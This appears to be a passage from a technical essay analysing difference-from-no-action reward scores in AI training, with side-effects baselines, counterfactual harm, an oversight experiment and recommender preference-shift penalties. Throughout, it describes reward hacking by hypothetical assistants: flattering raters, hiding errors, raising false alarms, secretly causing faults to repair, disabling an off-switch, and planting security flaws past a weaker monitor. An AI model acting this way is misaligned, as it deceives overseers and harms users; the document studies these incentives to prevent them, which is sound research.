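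estimated outcome = V(a) + m(a)

estimated no-action outcome = V(0) + n(a)

D(a) = V(a) − V(0) + m(a) − n(a)

V(0) is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action scores highest. Raw approval ranks actions by V(a) + m(a), and the difference score ranks them by V(a) + m(a) − n(a). Only the n(a) term changes the system's incentives. If n(a) were the same for every action, the invariance proof would apply and the incentives would not change.

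When n does vary, D uses an action-dependent baseline. Thomas and Brunskill observe that such a baseline can bias the gradient, because it can no longer be factored out of the sum over actions. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that this had happened unnoticed in the code behind several published methods, and that their improvements came from the bias. Thomas and Brunskill also show how to remove the bias by adding the baseline back at a later stage, but doing so here would restore raw approval. A difference score can discourage manipulation only if it biases the gradient and the bias works against manipulation.

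Subtracting the no-action estimate cancels a distortion when the action distorts both estimates equally. Suppose a charming report gives the rater too high an opinion of everything about the server, including how it would have run on its own. Then m(a) = n(a), and the assistant gains nothing from this kind of goodwill.

The distortion cancels exactly only if it adds the same amount to both estimates. If the report instead leads her to multiply both by 1.5, a true gain of 2 becomes a score of 3. Flattery would then raise the score only when the assistant had also done useful work. A rating scale that stops at 10 can produce the opposite error. If her honest estimates are 8 and 6 and she is inclined to add 3 to each, she can write down only 10 and 9, so a true gain of 2 is scored as 1.

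An action that distorts only the rater's view of the outcome keeps its whole reward, since n(a) = 0 and m(a) stays in the score. This happens when an agent deletes error messages about damage it caused. The rater thinks the work went well and has no reason to change her view of what would have happened without the agent's work.

Unlike raw approval, the difference score can also reward the assistant for the rater's mistakes about what would have happened if it had done nothing. If an action leads her to believe wrongly that inaction would have been a disaster, the error n(a) is negative, and subtracting it raises the score. This can happen even if she is entirely right about the state of the server.

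The same arithmetic applies to honest reports. The assistant rightly gains by telling the rater about a real impending crash that she did not know about, but it loses by reassuring her when she wrongly fears that a crash was coming. Suppose she would rate inaction at 4 when the correct rating is 6, and the assistant has fixed a fault and brought the server to 8. The assistant scores 4 if it keeps quiet and 2 if it mentions that the server had been in decent shape anyway. Under raw approval, it would score 8 either way.

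A rater's pessimism about inaction can distort the system's choices even when the system did nothing to cause that pessimism. Suppose again that the rater thinks an unattended server is worth 4, and that she can see how the server is running. If the assistant restarts it for no reason and leaves it at 6, she credits the restart with 2 points. If the assistant does nothing and she knows this, she sees that an unattended server is worth 6 and the score is 0, so training teaches the assistant to intervene needlessly.

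Whether subtraction reduces error overall depends on how closely her two mistakes move together. Suppose that, across the actions a system might take, m and n have standard deviations σₘ and σₙ and correlation ρ. The variance of the error that remains in the difference score is

σₘ² + σₙ² − 2ρ σₘ σₙ

This is smaller than σₘ², the variance of the error in raw approval, only if ρ is greater than σₙ / (2σₘ), which is one half when the two kinds of mistake are equally large. Below that threshold, she adds more error by estimating the no-action outcome than she removes by subtracting it.

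Even a high correlation is only limited reassurance, because it describes typical actions. Training searches for actions with unusually high scores, and it will find the ones among them for which m and n diverge.

### A server assistant under three scoring rules

Suppose an assistant looks after a company's server, and the rater scores how well the server will run over the next month. If the assistant does nothing, the true value is 6. The assistant has four other options.

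The assistant can fix a fault, which raises the server's value to 8, and the rater judges this correctly. It can leave the server alone and write a flattering report about her setup, so that she expects a value of 9 both with and without the assistant. It can make a change that damages the server, lowering its true value to 4, and hide the errors so that she thinks the value is 8. Or it can leave the server alone and report that it has just prevented a crash. She then correctly values the server at 6 but believes it would otherwise have fallen to 2.

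| Action | True value | Her estimate of the outcome (raw approval) | Her estimate of no action | Difference score | Difference from a measured baseline of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the fault | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Flatter the rater | 6 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| Hide errors | 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Raise a false alarm | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Flattery scores highest under raw approval. Under the difference score it scores lowest, as intended, but the false alarm now scores highest. Under both rules the assistant leaves the fault unfixed and the server stays at 6, so the new rule changes the kind of manipulation without helping the company.

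Developers could measure the no-action outcome instead of asking the rater about it, for instance by leaving a comparable server alone. The last column assumes that this measurement is perfect. The false alarm then earns nothing, because the assistant cannot change the measurement by lying to the rater. But flattery again scores highest. Every figure in that column is raw approval minus 6, so by the invariance proof this rule has the same best policy as raw approval.

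Subtracting the rater's own no-action estimate cancels the effect of flattery if the flattery raises that estimate as much as it raises her rating of the action. But the assistant can then increase its score by raising a false alarm, which lowers her estimate of how things would go if it did nothing. Measuring the baseline in a way the assistant cannot influence prevents this, but flattery then increases the score because it raises the action's rating and leaves the baseline unchanged.

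Hiding errors scores the same as honest repair under all three rules, although it leaves the server four points worse. Changing the no-action estimate can't separate them, because the rater is wrong about the outcome of the action. She would need a better view of the actual server. Alternatively, both estimates could come from someone the action has not influenced, but that is a different proposal from subtraction.

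How badly the difference score performs depends on the numbers. If the false alarm had lowered her no-action estimate by only 1, it would have scored 1, and fixing the fault would have tied for first place with hiding errors. In general, a false alarm beats honest work when it lowers the rater's no-action estimate by more than the work would actually improve the outcome, so the danger is greatest where things are already going well. If a server left alone merits 9.5 out of 10, the best possible repair scores 0.5, while a frightening enough false alarm could score 9.5.

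The assistant can also fix the fault and claim to have prevented a crash. The rater then compares 8 with 2 and gives it a 6, the highest score available for real work combined with a lie of that size. The company gets its repair, but the rater now believes that her server nearly failed and may spend money on equipment she does not need. Under raw approval, the corresponding combination is a repair with a flattering report. In practice, such manipulation might be hard to notice because the work that comes with it is good.

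### Adding up scores over several actions

So far, this section has considered each action separately. If training adds up difference scores over a series of actions, a system can raise its total score by making inaction actually worse, even when the rater makes no mistakes.

Suppose that an unattended server would stay at 6 if the assistant does nothing on Monday, but would drop to 2 if the assistant loosens a memory limit. On Tuesday, the assistant brings the server to 8 in either case. Tuesday's score is 8 − 6 = 2 if the assistant did nothing on Monday and 8 − 2 = 6 if it loosened the limit. The rater is right both times, because with the limit loosened, the server really would have dropped to 2 without Tuesday's action.

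The total depends on how she scored Monday's change. If she assumed that nobody would repair the damage, she scored the loosened limit at 2 − 6 = −4, and the two days add up to 2, the same as for the assistant that did no damage. But approval is supposed to take an action's expected later consequences into account. If she expected the assistant to repair the damage on Tuesday, she judged that the server would reach 8 with or without Monday's change and scored the change at 0. The total is then 6, against 2 for honest work, and training on the total teaches the assistant to cause damage so that it can repair it.

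An ordinary variance-reduction baseline does not create this problem. An algorithm subtracts it only when deciding how to adjust the action taken at that moment, and never counts it for or against earlier actions. Myopic optimisation, which trains each action only on its own immediate score, also avoids the problem. Damage done on Monday then scores 0, the same as doing nothing, whatever happens on Tuesday.

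### No action as an option in comparisons

RLHF usually learns from choices between outputs, so a developer could leave numbers out of it and show the rater one output at a time, asking whether it is better than no action. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that she prefers output a is

P(a preferred to no action) = σ( r(a) − r(0) )

where r(0) is the hidden score of inaction. Her answers reveal r(a) − r(0) for each output, and subtracting one such figure from another gives the gap between any two outputs. Suppose that one answer beats no answer 95% of the time, a lead of 3, and another does so 73% of the time, a lead of 1. The first should then beat the second by 2, or 88% of the time. If the rater would indeed choose it 88% of the time when she sees them side by side, both kinds of comparison teach the same reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. By the result from *Direct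 Preference Optimization*, they then have the same optimal policy as well.

Scoring an action by its difference from no action gives the developer a meaningful zero, which ordinary comparisons lack. With r(0) set to 0, a positive score means that the rater thinks an answer is better than no action. This matters if the system can decline to act. When the available answers are worth −1 and −3, ordinary comparisons favour the −1, but a system trained with a meaningful zero can stay silent. The developer can also get this zero by including "no action" among the options in ordinary comparisons, without making it one side of every pair.

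The agreement between the two methods depends on the rater having a single consistent scale. If her preferences are circular, no set of scores fits her choices, and the ranking depends on which option the others are compared with. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for circular preferences in language models used as judges. They had each judge compare answers from sets of three models to the same instructions. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, was inconsistent on 21% to 23%.

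Rankings based on comparisons with one fixed model changed with the choice of that model. When Xu and colleagues instead compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the results, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human rankings rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. The gain is modest, and the judges they used are now old. Their fixed baseline was also always another model's answer. Inaction may be an odder baseline, since a judge has to imagine it.

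Even when preferences are not circular, they may not fit a single scale, and then the choice of comparison also matters. Suppose raters prefer a to no action 95% of the time and b to no action 90% of the time, but prefer b when they see both. Comparing each output with no action leads to a. The scheme that Christiano described on Arbital compares each output with a fresh sample from the system being trained, and of these two outputs it would lead to b.

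Even a perfectly consistent rater may give too little information if outputs are compared only with inaction. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) notes that comparisons can determine every option's score only if they link all the options, directly or through others. Comparing each output with inaction meets this requirement. But Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the accuracy of the scores also depends on which pairs the rater sees. Inaction is a poor choice for comparison when nearly every output beats it. An output that scores 5 above inaction wins 99.3% of the time and one that scores 6 above it wins 99.8%, so in a thousand comparisons each, the first would lose about seven times and the second two or three times. When the two are compared with each other, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a hundred comparisons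 would normally be enough to identify it.

Manipulation breaks the agreement in another way. When the rater compares an output with no action, the advantage she perceives is the difference score D(a), which includes n(a). With the estimates in the table, she prefers the false alarm to no action 98% of the time, fixing the fault and hiding errors 88% of the time each, and flattery half the time. A reward model trained on these choices ranks the false alarm first.

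The result of an ordinary comparison would depend on what she can see. If the assistant has tried both options on separate copies of the server and she can inspect the results, she compares the repaired server at 8 with the other at 6, and the repair wins 88% of the time. The false alarm about a crash doesn't help the other option, because she can see that the server without that intervention is still running. If she is choosing between two written proposals, the false alarm works here too. After reading that a crash is coming, she may expect one under any plan that does not claim to prevent it, and lower her score for the honest repair from 8 to 4.

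Ordinary comparisons can also cancel flattery if the rater reads both reports before judging either. If the flattering report raises her opinion of both servers by 3, she compares 9 for the flatterer with 11 for the repair, and the repair wins as often as it should. If it raises her opinion of only the flatterer's server, she compares 9 with 8, and the flatterer wins 73% of the time. Flattery cancels when one person judges both options in the same frame of mind, and this works as well with another output as with inaction.

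## What counts as taking no action

Suppose the server assistant has been running since Monday, and a rater scores what it does on Wednesday. "No action" could mean that it does nothing on Wednesday, that it has done nothing since Monday, or that the company never installed it. It could also mean following a cautious maintenance routine. Each meaning can give a different number to subtract. Researchers who study side effects, the unwanted changes an AI system makes while pursuing its goal, have compared these options in detail.

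### Five baselines

In side-effects research, designers usually add a penalty to the reward. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁ ; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state departs from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty. A designer can choose the baseline in several ways:

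| Baseline | What the actual state is measured against |
|---|---|
| Starting state | The world as it was when the system began |
| Inaction from the start | The world as it would be if the system had done nothing since the episode began |
| Stepwise inaction | The world as it would be if the system had done nothing in place of its latest action |
| Default or "safe" policy | The world as it would be if the system had followed a routine chosen by the designer |
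| Never switched on | The world as it would be if nobody had turned the system on |

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) uses the world in which the AI was never turned on as its baseline.

The measure d also varies. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability, which is the average loss in the agent's ability to reach each possible state of its world. Turner and colleagues proposed attainable utility preservation, which counts any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Both penalise the agent for changes, whereas a difference score rewards it for improvements. Some known faults come from the penalty and so disappear under a difference score, while others take a new form.

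### Natural change

Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. Once the customer eats the sushi, nothing can restore the starting state. With the starting state as the baseline, agents trained with either of the two measures took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. With either inaction baseline, they left it alone, because the customer would have eaten it if the agent had done nothing.

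A rater's beliefs also change without the assistant's influence. Suppose a designer penalises the assistant for any change in the rater's beliefs since Monday morning, and a colleague then emails the rater that the hardware is ageing. The assistant can avoid a penalty by intercepting the email. If the baseline is instead what the rater would have believed without the assistant, intercepting the email incurs the penalty.

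A difference score that uses the starting state as its baseline credits the assistant for changes it did not cause. If a traffic spike has slowed the server to a value of 4 and the spike passes overnight, the server may return to 7 while the assistant does nothing, and the assistant scores +3. Subtracting a fixed 4 does not change which action is best on that server, but an assistant that can choose its server can score higher by picking one that is already recovering.

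### Undoing good work

Measuring from inaction since the start causes a different problem. In another grid world from Krakovna and colleagues, a vase on a conveyor belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break, which researchers call offsetting. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every remaining step. Versions that penalised only permanent losses of options avoided offsetting, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible.

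Turner and colleagues found the same behaviour. Their agent behaved well in all five test environments with the stepwise baseline, but it put the vase back when the baseline was inaction from the start, and it blocked a pallet on its way to a person when the baseline was the starting state. These very small simulations were built to test whether a baseline creates a particular incentive, so they do not show how often the problem would occur in practice.

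A difference score gives the agent no reason to break the vase if the rater values it intact. But offsetting could return if designers also penalized changes to the rater's beliefs. The assistant might warn her that a disk is failing, get her approval for the warning, and then reassure her until she believed what she would have believed without the warning.

Some offsetting is desirable. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and may let in wind that knocks over a vase if it leaves the door open. A stepwise baseline that forecasts later effects penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel the penalty. A baseline of inaction from the start gives the agent a reason to close the door, but also a reason to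 put a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt.

According to Lindner and colleagues, Krakovna's group later proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding every state in which the task is complete, so that the agent loses reward if it undoes the task. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that many tasks have no clear moment of completion. They suggest a causal model that separates the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent should not undo, from the side effects of the agent's method, which it may reverse.

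### Delayed effects

The stepwise baseline prevents harmful offsetting by comparing each action only with doing nothing at that step. But if the comparison covers only the next moment, it misses delayed effects. An agent that puts a vase on the belt has broken nothing yet, and by the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so the baseline includes the breakage. Krakovna and colleagues therefore forecast what happens after the action and after doing nothing, assuming the agent does nothing from then on, and compare the two futures. They call these forecasts inaction rollouts.

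The penalty can depend heavily on what the forecast assumes about the agent's later behaviour. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If it does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so a comparison that allows for this gives disabling the switch a penalty of only 1. If the comparison instead assumes that the agent is shut down, the penalty is 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor used in their experiments, γ = 0.996.

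A rater who judges an action by its expected later consequences makes a similar forecast in her head. If she assumes the assistant will do nothing more, she will undervalue any job with several steps. For example, taking a database offline looks purely harmful unless she expects the assistant to move it and bring it back online. Lindner and colleagues make the same objection to inaction rollouts, under which an agent can jump but cannot plan its landing. They suggest forecasting with the agent's current policy instead.

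When people add up difference scores, that suggestion brings back the problem of the loosened memory limit. The rater assumed there would be a later repair when she scored the damage, but not when she scored Tuesday's repair. To be consistent, she could assume that an assistant that did nothing on Tuesday would make the repair on Wednesday. Tuesday's repair would then earn credit only for restoring the server a day sooner. This removes most of the gain from causing faults, but also most of the reward for honest repairs.

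### A fault caused in secret and then repaired

Unlike a penalty, a difference score can give the agent points for closing the door. Opening it might score −3 and closing it +3, for a total of 0, which is fair as long as the rater noticed the door opening.

Suppose the server is worth 6 and would stay at 6 if left alone. On Monday the assistant secretly changes a setting, which lowers the value to 3. The rater sees nothing wrong and scores Monday at 0. On Tuesday she discovers the fault but not its cause, and the assistant repairs it, bringing the server back to 6. Under a stepwise baseline, she compares this with 3, the value the server would have had if the assistant had done nothing on Tuesday. She therefore awards +3, so the assistant gains three points over the two days even though the server is worth the same as before.

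A baseline of inaction from the start of the episode gives a score of 0, because the server would have been worth 6 if the assistant had done nothing since Monday. The table compares this case with three others. Every baseline except the stepwise one is scored once, at the end. In the open case, the rater scores Monday's damage assuming that nobody will repair it.

| What happens | Stepwise total | Inaction from the start, measured correctly | Inaction from the start, guessed by the rater | Starting state |
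|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, no action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fault arises by itself, assistant repairs it | +3 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Assistant causes a fault openly, then repairs it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assistant causes a fault secretly, then repairs it | +3 | 0 | +3 | 0 |

Using inaction from the start as the baseline solves the problem only if the rater estimates the no-action value correctly. If she thinks the fault arose by itself, she will assume that it would have developed without the assistant too. She will then put the no-action value at 3 and award +3, just as she would with the stepwise baseline. She needs evidence unaffected by the assistant's actions, such as a comparable server that it never touched.

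Comparing the outcome with a valuation written down on Monday morning would also expose the trick, but that makes the starting state the baseline. A genuine repair then scores zero, because the server ends the week where it began. The assistant still has a reason to make the repair, since leaving a natural fault alone would score −3, but the score no longer measures how much the repair was worth.

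Measuring from the start also requires care over when to award points. If the rater compares the server with the no-action outcome every evening and adds up the results, a genuine repair on Tuesday earns +3 again on Wednesday and on every later day. Scoring once at the end avoids this but makes it harder to tell which action earned the points. Myopic optimisation removes the reason to cause the secret fault even with a stepwise baseline, as it did for the memory limit.

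### When doing nothing is dangerous, or people rely on the system

If an AI system is driving a car on a highway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Lindner and colleagues use this example to argue that inaction is a poor baseline for any system in continuous control. The problem is worst with the stepwise version, which assumes that the system lets go of the wheel at the current moment. Krakovna and colleagues point out that on a winding road, the system would also escape a penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would have spilled anyway in the crash caused by inaction.

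A difference score still ranks a dry car above a wet one, since both are measured against the same crash. But if the rater gives nearly full marks to any drive that avoids a crash, the scores may differ too little for the AI to learn much from them. A better default would be to keep following the road. Krakovna and colleagues suggest this, but add that such a default is hard to define without reference to the task.

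There is some disagreement about what a default is for. Lindner and colleagues say the baseline should be a safe policy. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) says it should represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe, because its purpose is to exclude outcomes the agent did not cause. For the car, a safe policy means staying on the road and the physical default is a crash. The paper leaves the choice of baseline to future work. (Some proposals use a safe policy for another purpose, to determine whose views should judge the outcome.)

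A system can also affect people just by being there. Suppose staff without an assistant would check the disks themselves and keep the server at 5. After the company installs one, they stop checking, so the server would fall to 2 if the assistant did nothing. The assistant keeps the server at 6. It scores +4 compared with doing nothing, but only +1 compared with never having been installed. The other three points come from the staff's dependence on it. With a stepwise baseline, an assistant could raise its later scores by encouraging staff to stop checking.

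*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* avoids counting this dependence as a benefit because its baseline is the world in which the AI was never switched on. It compares probabilities over many possible worlds instead of two particular histories. Lindner and colleagues consider this an advantage because even a harmless action can lead to a very different history in a chaotic environment. Conversations can also diverge after a few turns, so a single run without the system would be a noisy measure of what it contributed.

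### Silence, refusals and standard replies

A chatbot has no obvious way of doing nothing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests one for an AI that answers questions about the future. To prevent self-fulfilling prophecies, the AI estimates the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer has no influence on the world, for example because someone deletes the answer at once. The paper warns that if the imagined situation contradicts what the AI has learned, any probability could appear valid.

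Deleting a forecast before anyone reads it may leave the world much as it was, but deleting a reply still affects the person waiting for it, who has to interpret the silence. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether his chest pain needs attention. If he gets no reply, he may wait and hope, an outcome the rater values at 2. A refusal might lead him to look for help elsewhere, which she values at 4. A standard reply telling him to see a doctor might be worth 8.

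A vague answer worth 5 then scores +3 against silence, +1 against a refusal and −3 against the standard reply. The ranking of possible answers is the same in all three cases, but only the last score shows that the user would have been better off with the standard reply. Developers who treat a positive score as evidence that the chatbot helped would reach different conclusions depending on which null action they specified.

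The meaning of silence can also change during a conversation. If an assistant usually reports problems, the rater will take silence to mean that all is well. But if the assistant told her on Monday to assume the worst whenever she hears nothing, she will take silence on Tuesday to mean disaster. Her estimate for a silent Tuesday might then drop from 6 to 2, and under a stepwise baseline a routine message that all is well would earn four points. Measuring from the start of the conversation removes this gain if the rater can work out what she would have thought without Monday's instruction.

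### Harm compared with a default

The choice of default matters more when designers give extra weight to harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing how a person fared with how they would have fared if the system had taken a default action. With U for the person's utility, expected harm and benefit are

harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

benefit = E[ max(0, U(actual) − U(default)) ]

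The paper proves that benefit minus harm equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. A difference score measures this quantity when the rater makes no mistakes, so it can hide harm that is offset by an equal benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. If utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the figures are:

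| | Survival | Benefit | Harm | Difference from no treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

For every ten patients, treatment 2 kills one who would have survived untreated, but a difference score rates the two treatments equally. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting an additional λ times the harm from the score, which favours treatment 1 for any positive λ. They also applied this penalty to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, using a zero dose as the default. In the model, a dose slightly below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

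A rater needs more information to calculate harm than to calculate the difference, which requires only the average outcome with and without treatment. A trial can measure those averages, but it can't show how often treatment kills people who would have lived without it, because nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. Richens and colleagues argue that the effort is necessary. They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions and outcomes will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment. This includes objectives learned from human feedback.

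When harm has extra weight, changing the default can change which action is best. Suppose one repair leaves a server worth 7 for certain, while another leaves it worth 10 or 5 with equal chance, for an average of 7.5. If the default is worth 5, neither repair can do harm, so the risky one scores higher. If the default is worth 7, the risky repair has an expected harm of 1. With λ = 1, its score falls to 6.5, below the safe repair's 7.

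The mathematics does not determine the right default. Richens and colleagues compare a doctor who should give treatment 1 under clinical guidelines with a passer-by who has no duty to help. Neither gives any treatment, and the patient dies in both cases. The paper takes treatment 1 as the default for the doctor, who therefore did harm, and no treatment as the default for the passer-by, who therefore only failed to help. The defaults differ because the two people had different duties.

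*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) uses a default level of utility instead of a default action, but its verdicts also change with the default. It says that in a case of euthanasia "reasonable people can disagree" about which default is appropriate. Richens and colleagues accept that the practitioner has to choose the default. They regard this as an advantage, because whether an action was harmful is ambiguous until someone names the alternative to compare it with.

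Naming the alternative makes the question clearer, but developers still have to make a moral judgement when they choose it. If a company pays for an assistant to install every security update and the assistant installs only half, it has done some good compared with inaction and some harm compared with doing its job. Calling inaction the neutral baseline would mean deciding that the assistant had no duty to install the rest.

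### A cautious default in an oversight experiment

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, tested a method that relies on a cautious default. In their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, a capable AI agent proposes several actions and gives each a utility U. Weaker AI overseers also score each action, and the method selects the action with the highest value of

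U(a) − λ Σᵢ |qᵢ(a) − qᵢ(a₀)|

where a₀ is the conservative baseline action and qᵢ(a) is overseer i's score for action a. After each choice, λ changes according to

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm the chosen action did, on a scale from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm the designers will tolerate, and η is a step size. The system becomes more cautious after doing harm and slightly less cautious after a harmless choice. The paper proves that the average harm eventually settles at or below α. The proof works because a large enough λ makes the system always choose the baseline, which the paper assumes does no harm.

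In their main experiment, the baseline was a minimal attempt at the task. For each of 300 real software problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and the one with the least effort served as the baseline. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to plant a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed the patches in ten calls, each with only four random files from the project for context.

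| Selection rule | Patches chosen with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the most thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but the gain in usefulness was small. At the 5% target, it solved about seven more problems than the baseline did, and it accepted fifteen patches with planted flaws.

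Overman and Bayati also used text adventure games from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which tests whether agents behave ethically. These games have no option to do nothing, so the baseline was the action that broke the fewest ethical rules, and only avoidable violations counted as harm. In one game, a 10% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 10.9%, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In another, violations fell from 30% to 8.2% and reward from 435 to 332.

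They then tried four ways of choosing the baseline for the software problems, including the patch the overseers scored highest on average. With a 10% target, the rate of planted flaws stayed between 9.8% and 11.1%. This suggests that a designer can control the rate of harm without finding the perfect baseline, because λ adjusts to compensate. They reported only the rate of planted flaws for this comparison, so it is unclear whether the choice of baseline affected how many problems the system solved.

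Unlike a difference score, the method selects among actions without training the agent, and its penalty grows with any departure from the baseline, including one the overseers like. It also requires finding out afterwards whether each choice did harm. The researchers knew this because they had planted the flaws themselves. A rater misled by the system would report no harm, and λ would fall when it should rise. Overman and Bayati show that random errors in these reports average out over time, but errors consistently in one direction can keep the actual rate of harm above the target.

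## Penalising changes in the rater's beliefs

Side-effects researchers penalise a system for moving the world away from a baseline, and developers could apply the same idea to the rater's mind. Write b(a) for her beliefs and preferences after action a, and b(0) for those she would have had without it. The penalised score is

score(a) = R(a) − λ · d( b(a), b(0) )

where R(a) is her approval, d measures the distance between the two states of mind, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

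If the belief is a probability for a single claim, d can be the size of the change in that probability. For beliefs over many possibilities, d could be the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. It could also be the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ b(a) log( b(a) / b(0) ), which becomes very large if the action leaves her confident of something she would have thought nearly impossible. For preferences, d could measure how differently she would value the same set of outcomes.

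The difference score subtracts the value of an outcome, and if that value is the same for every action, the best action stays the same. A penalty can change the best action even when b(0) is fixed, because b(a) still depends on what the system does. Take the server assistant again. If it had done nothing, the rater would have put the server at 6, and she would also have put the no-action outcome at 6. Let d be the total change in those two estimates, and let λ be one half:

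| Action | True value | Raw approval | Total change in her estimates | Penalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Fix the fault | 8 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Flatter the rater | 6 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Hide errors | 4 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Raise a false alarm | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

Flattery and the false alarm no longer score highest. But the penalty also applies to honest work, because the rater notices that the server has improved. Once λ is above 1, the assistant scores highest by doing nothing. Hiding errors scores the same as the repair at every λ, because both leave the rater with the same beliefs.

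A designer could keep the difference score and penalise only changes in the rater's no-action estimate. With λ = 1, fixing the fault then scores 2, the false alarm 0 and flattery −3, which is a better result than any of the three earlier scoring rules gave. Hiding errors still scores 2. However, the penalty also discourages honest reassurance. In the earlier case where the rater underrated inaction by two points, correcting her already cut the assistant's score from 4 to 2, and the penalty cuts it to 0.

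### A recommender that pays for shifting its users

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built and tested a penalty of this kind in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender system trained to maximise long-term engagement can score higher by shifting users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. The usual engagement measure does not account for the shift itself, so a system could replace someone's tastes entirely and still score well.

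In their model, a user's preferences u and an item x are both lists of numbers, and the product x · u gives the user's engagement with the item. Nobody can observe u directly, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from records of what past feeds contained and what users chose. An assumed formula turns that estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice. Training adjusts the network to make these predictions match the choices users actually made.

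To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a feed, use the network to simulate a choice from that feed, add both to the user's history and repeat. Averaging many simulations gives the expected drift in preferences. Calculating the penalty also requires an estimate of how the same user would have changed under a different recommender. A second network infers the user's initial preferences from her later choices, and a third simulates her forwards from there.

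Carroll and colleagues compared the resulting shifts with two they were willing to call safe. One was no shift from the user's initial preferences, a proposal they call "very crude". The other was the "natural" shift, which would ideally be the way preferences develop in someone who could see all the available content and choose freely. No such person exists to supply data, so they used the shift under a recommender that picks items at random.

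Their measure of distance is

D = Σₜ E[ xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · u_safe,ₜ ]

This is how much more engaging the user finds her chosen items than she would have found them with the safe preferences. It is not strictly a distance, because it can be negative. A shift that makes the feed less engaging counts in the system's favour, so the penalty falls on shifts that increase engagement.

Write E for engagement judged by the user's current preferences, E₀ for engagement with the same items judged by her initial preferences, and Eₙ for engagement judged by her natural ones. Subtracting both penalties from engagement gives

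E − ν₁(E − E₀) − ν₂(E − Eₙ) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)E + ν₁E₀ + ν₂Eₙ

In the experiments, the three terms had equal weight (ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3). In effect, the user's past self and the self she would have become rate the feed alongside her present self.

The researchers tested this on simulated users, because checking the method requires knowing users' true preferences. Preferences were represented as directions on a circle, and users started near 130°. Their preferences then drifted, according to a model from economics, towards whatever preferences they expected their future feeds to satisfy. Users chose more predictably at 80° and 270°, and so gave more engagement there, with the larger gain at 270°. The table shows total engagement for recommenders that learned directly from the simulated users, averaged over 1,000 runs.

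| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by gathering users in one region of the circle, where they enjoyed a feed they would earlier have found worthless. The penalty kept users much closer to both safe shifts and reduced engagement by about 30%.

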